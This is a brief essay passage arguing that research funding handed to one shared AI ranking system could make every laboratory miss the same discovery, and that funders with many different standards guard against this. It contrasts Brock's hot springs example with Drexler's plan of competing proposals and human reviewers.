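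A funder can still limit the damage from choosing badly by leaving the choice to many people with different standards. Brock needed only one funder who found hot springs interesting. Drexler's plan includes competing proposals and human reviewers, so it allows for different standards but doesn't guarantee them. If every laboratory used the same AI system to rank proposals by their expected contribution to curing cancer, they could all miss the same discovery, even if each project were bounded, checked and well supervised.
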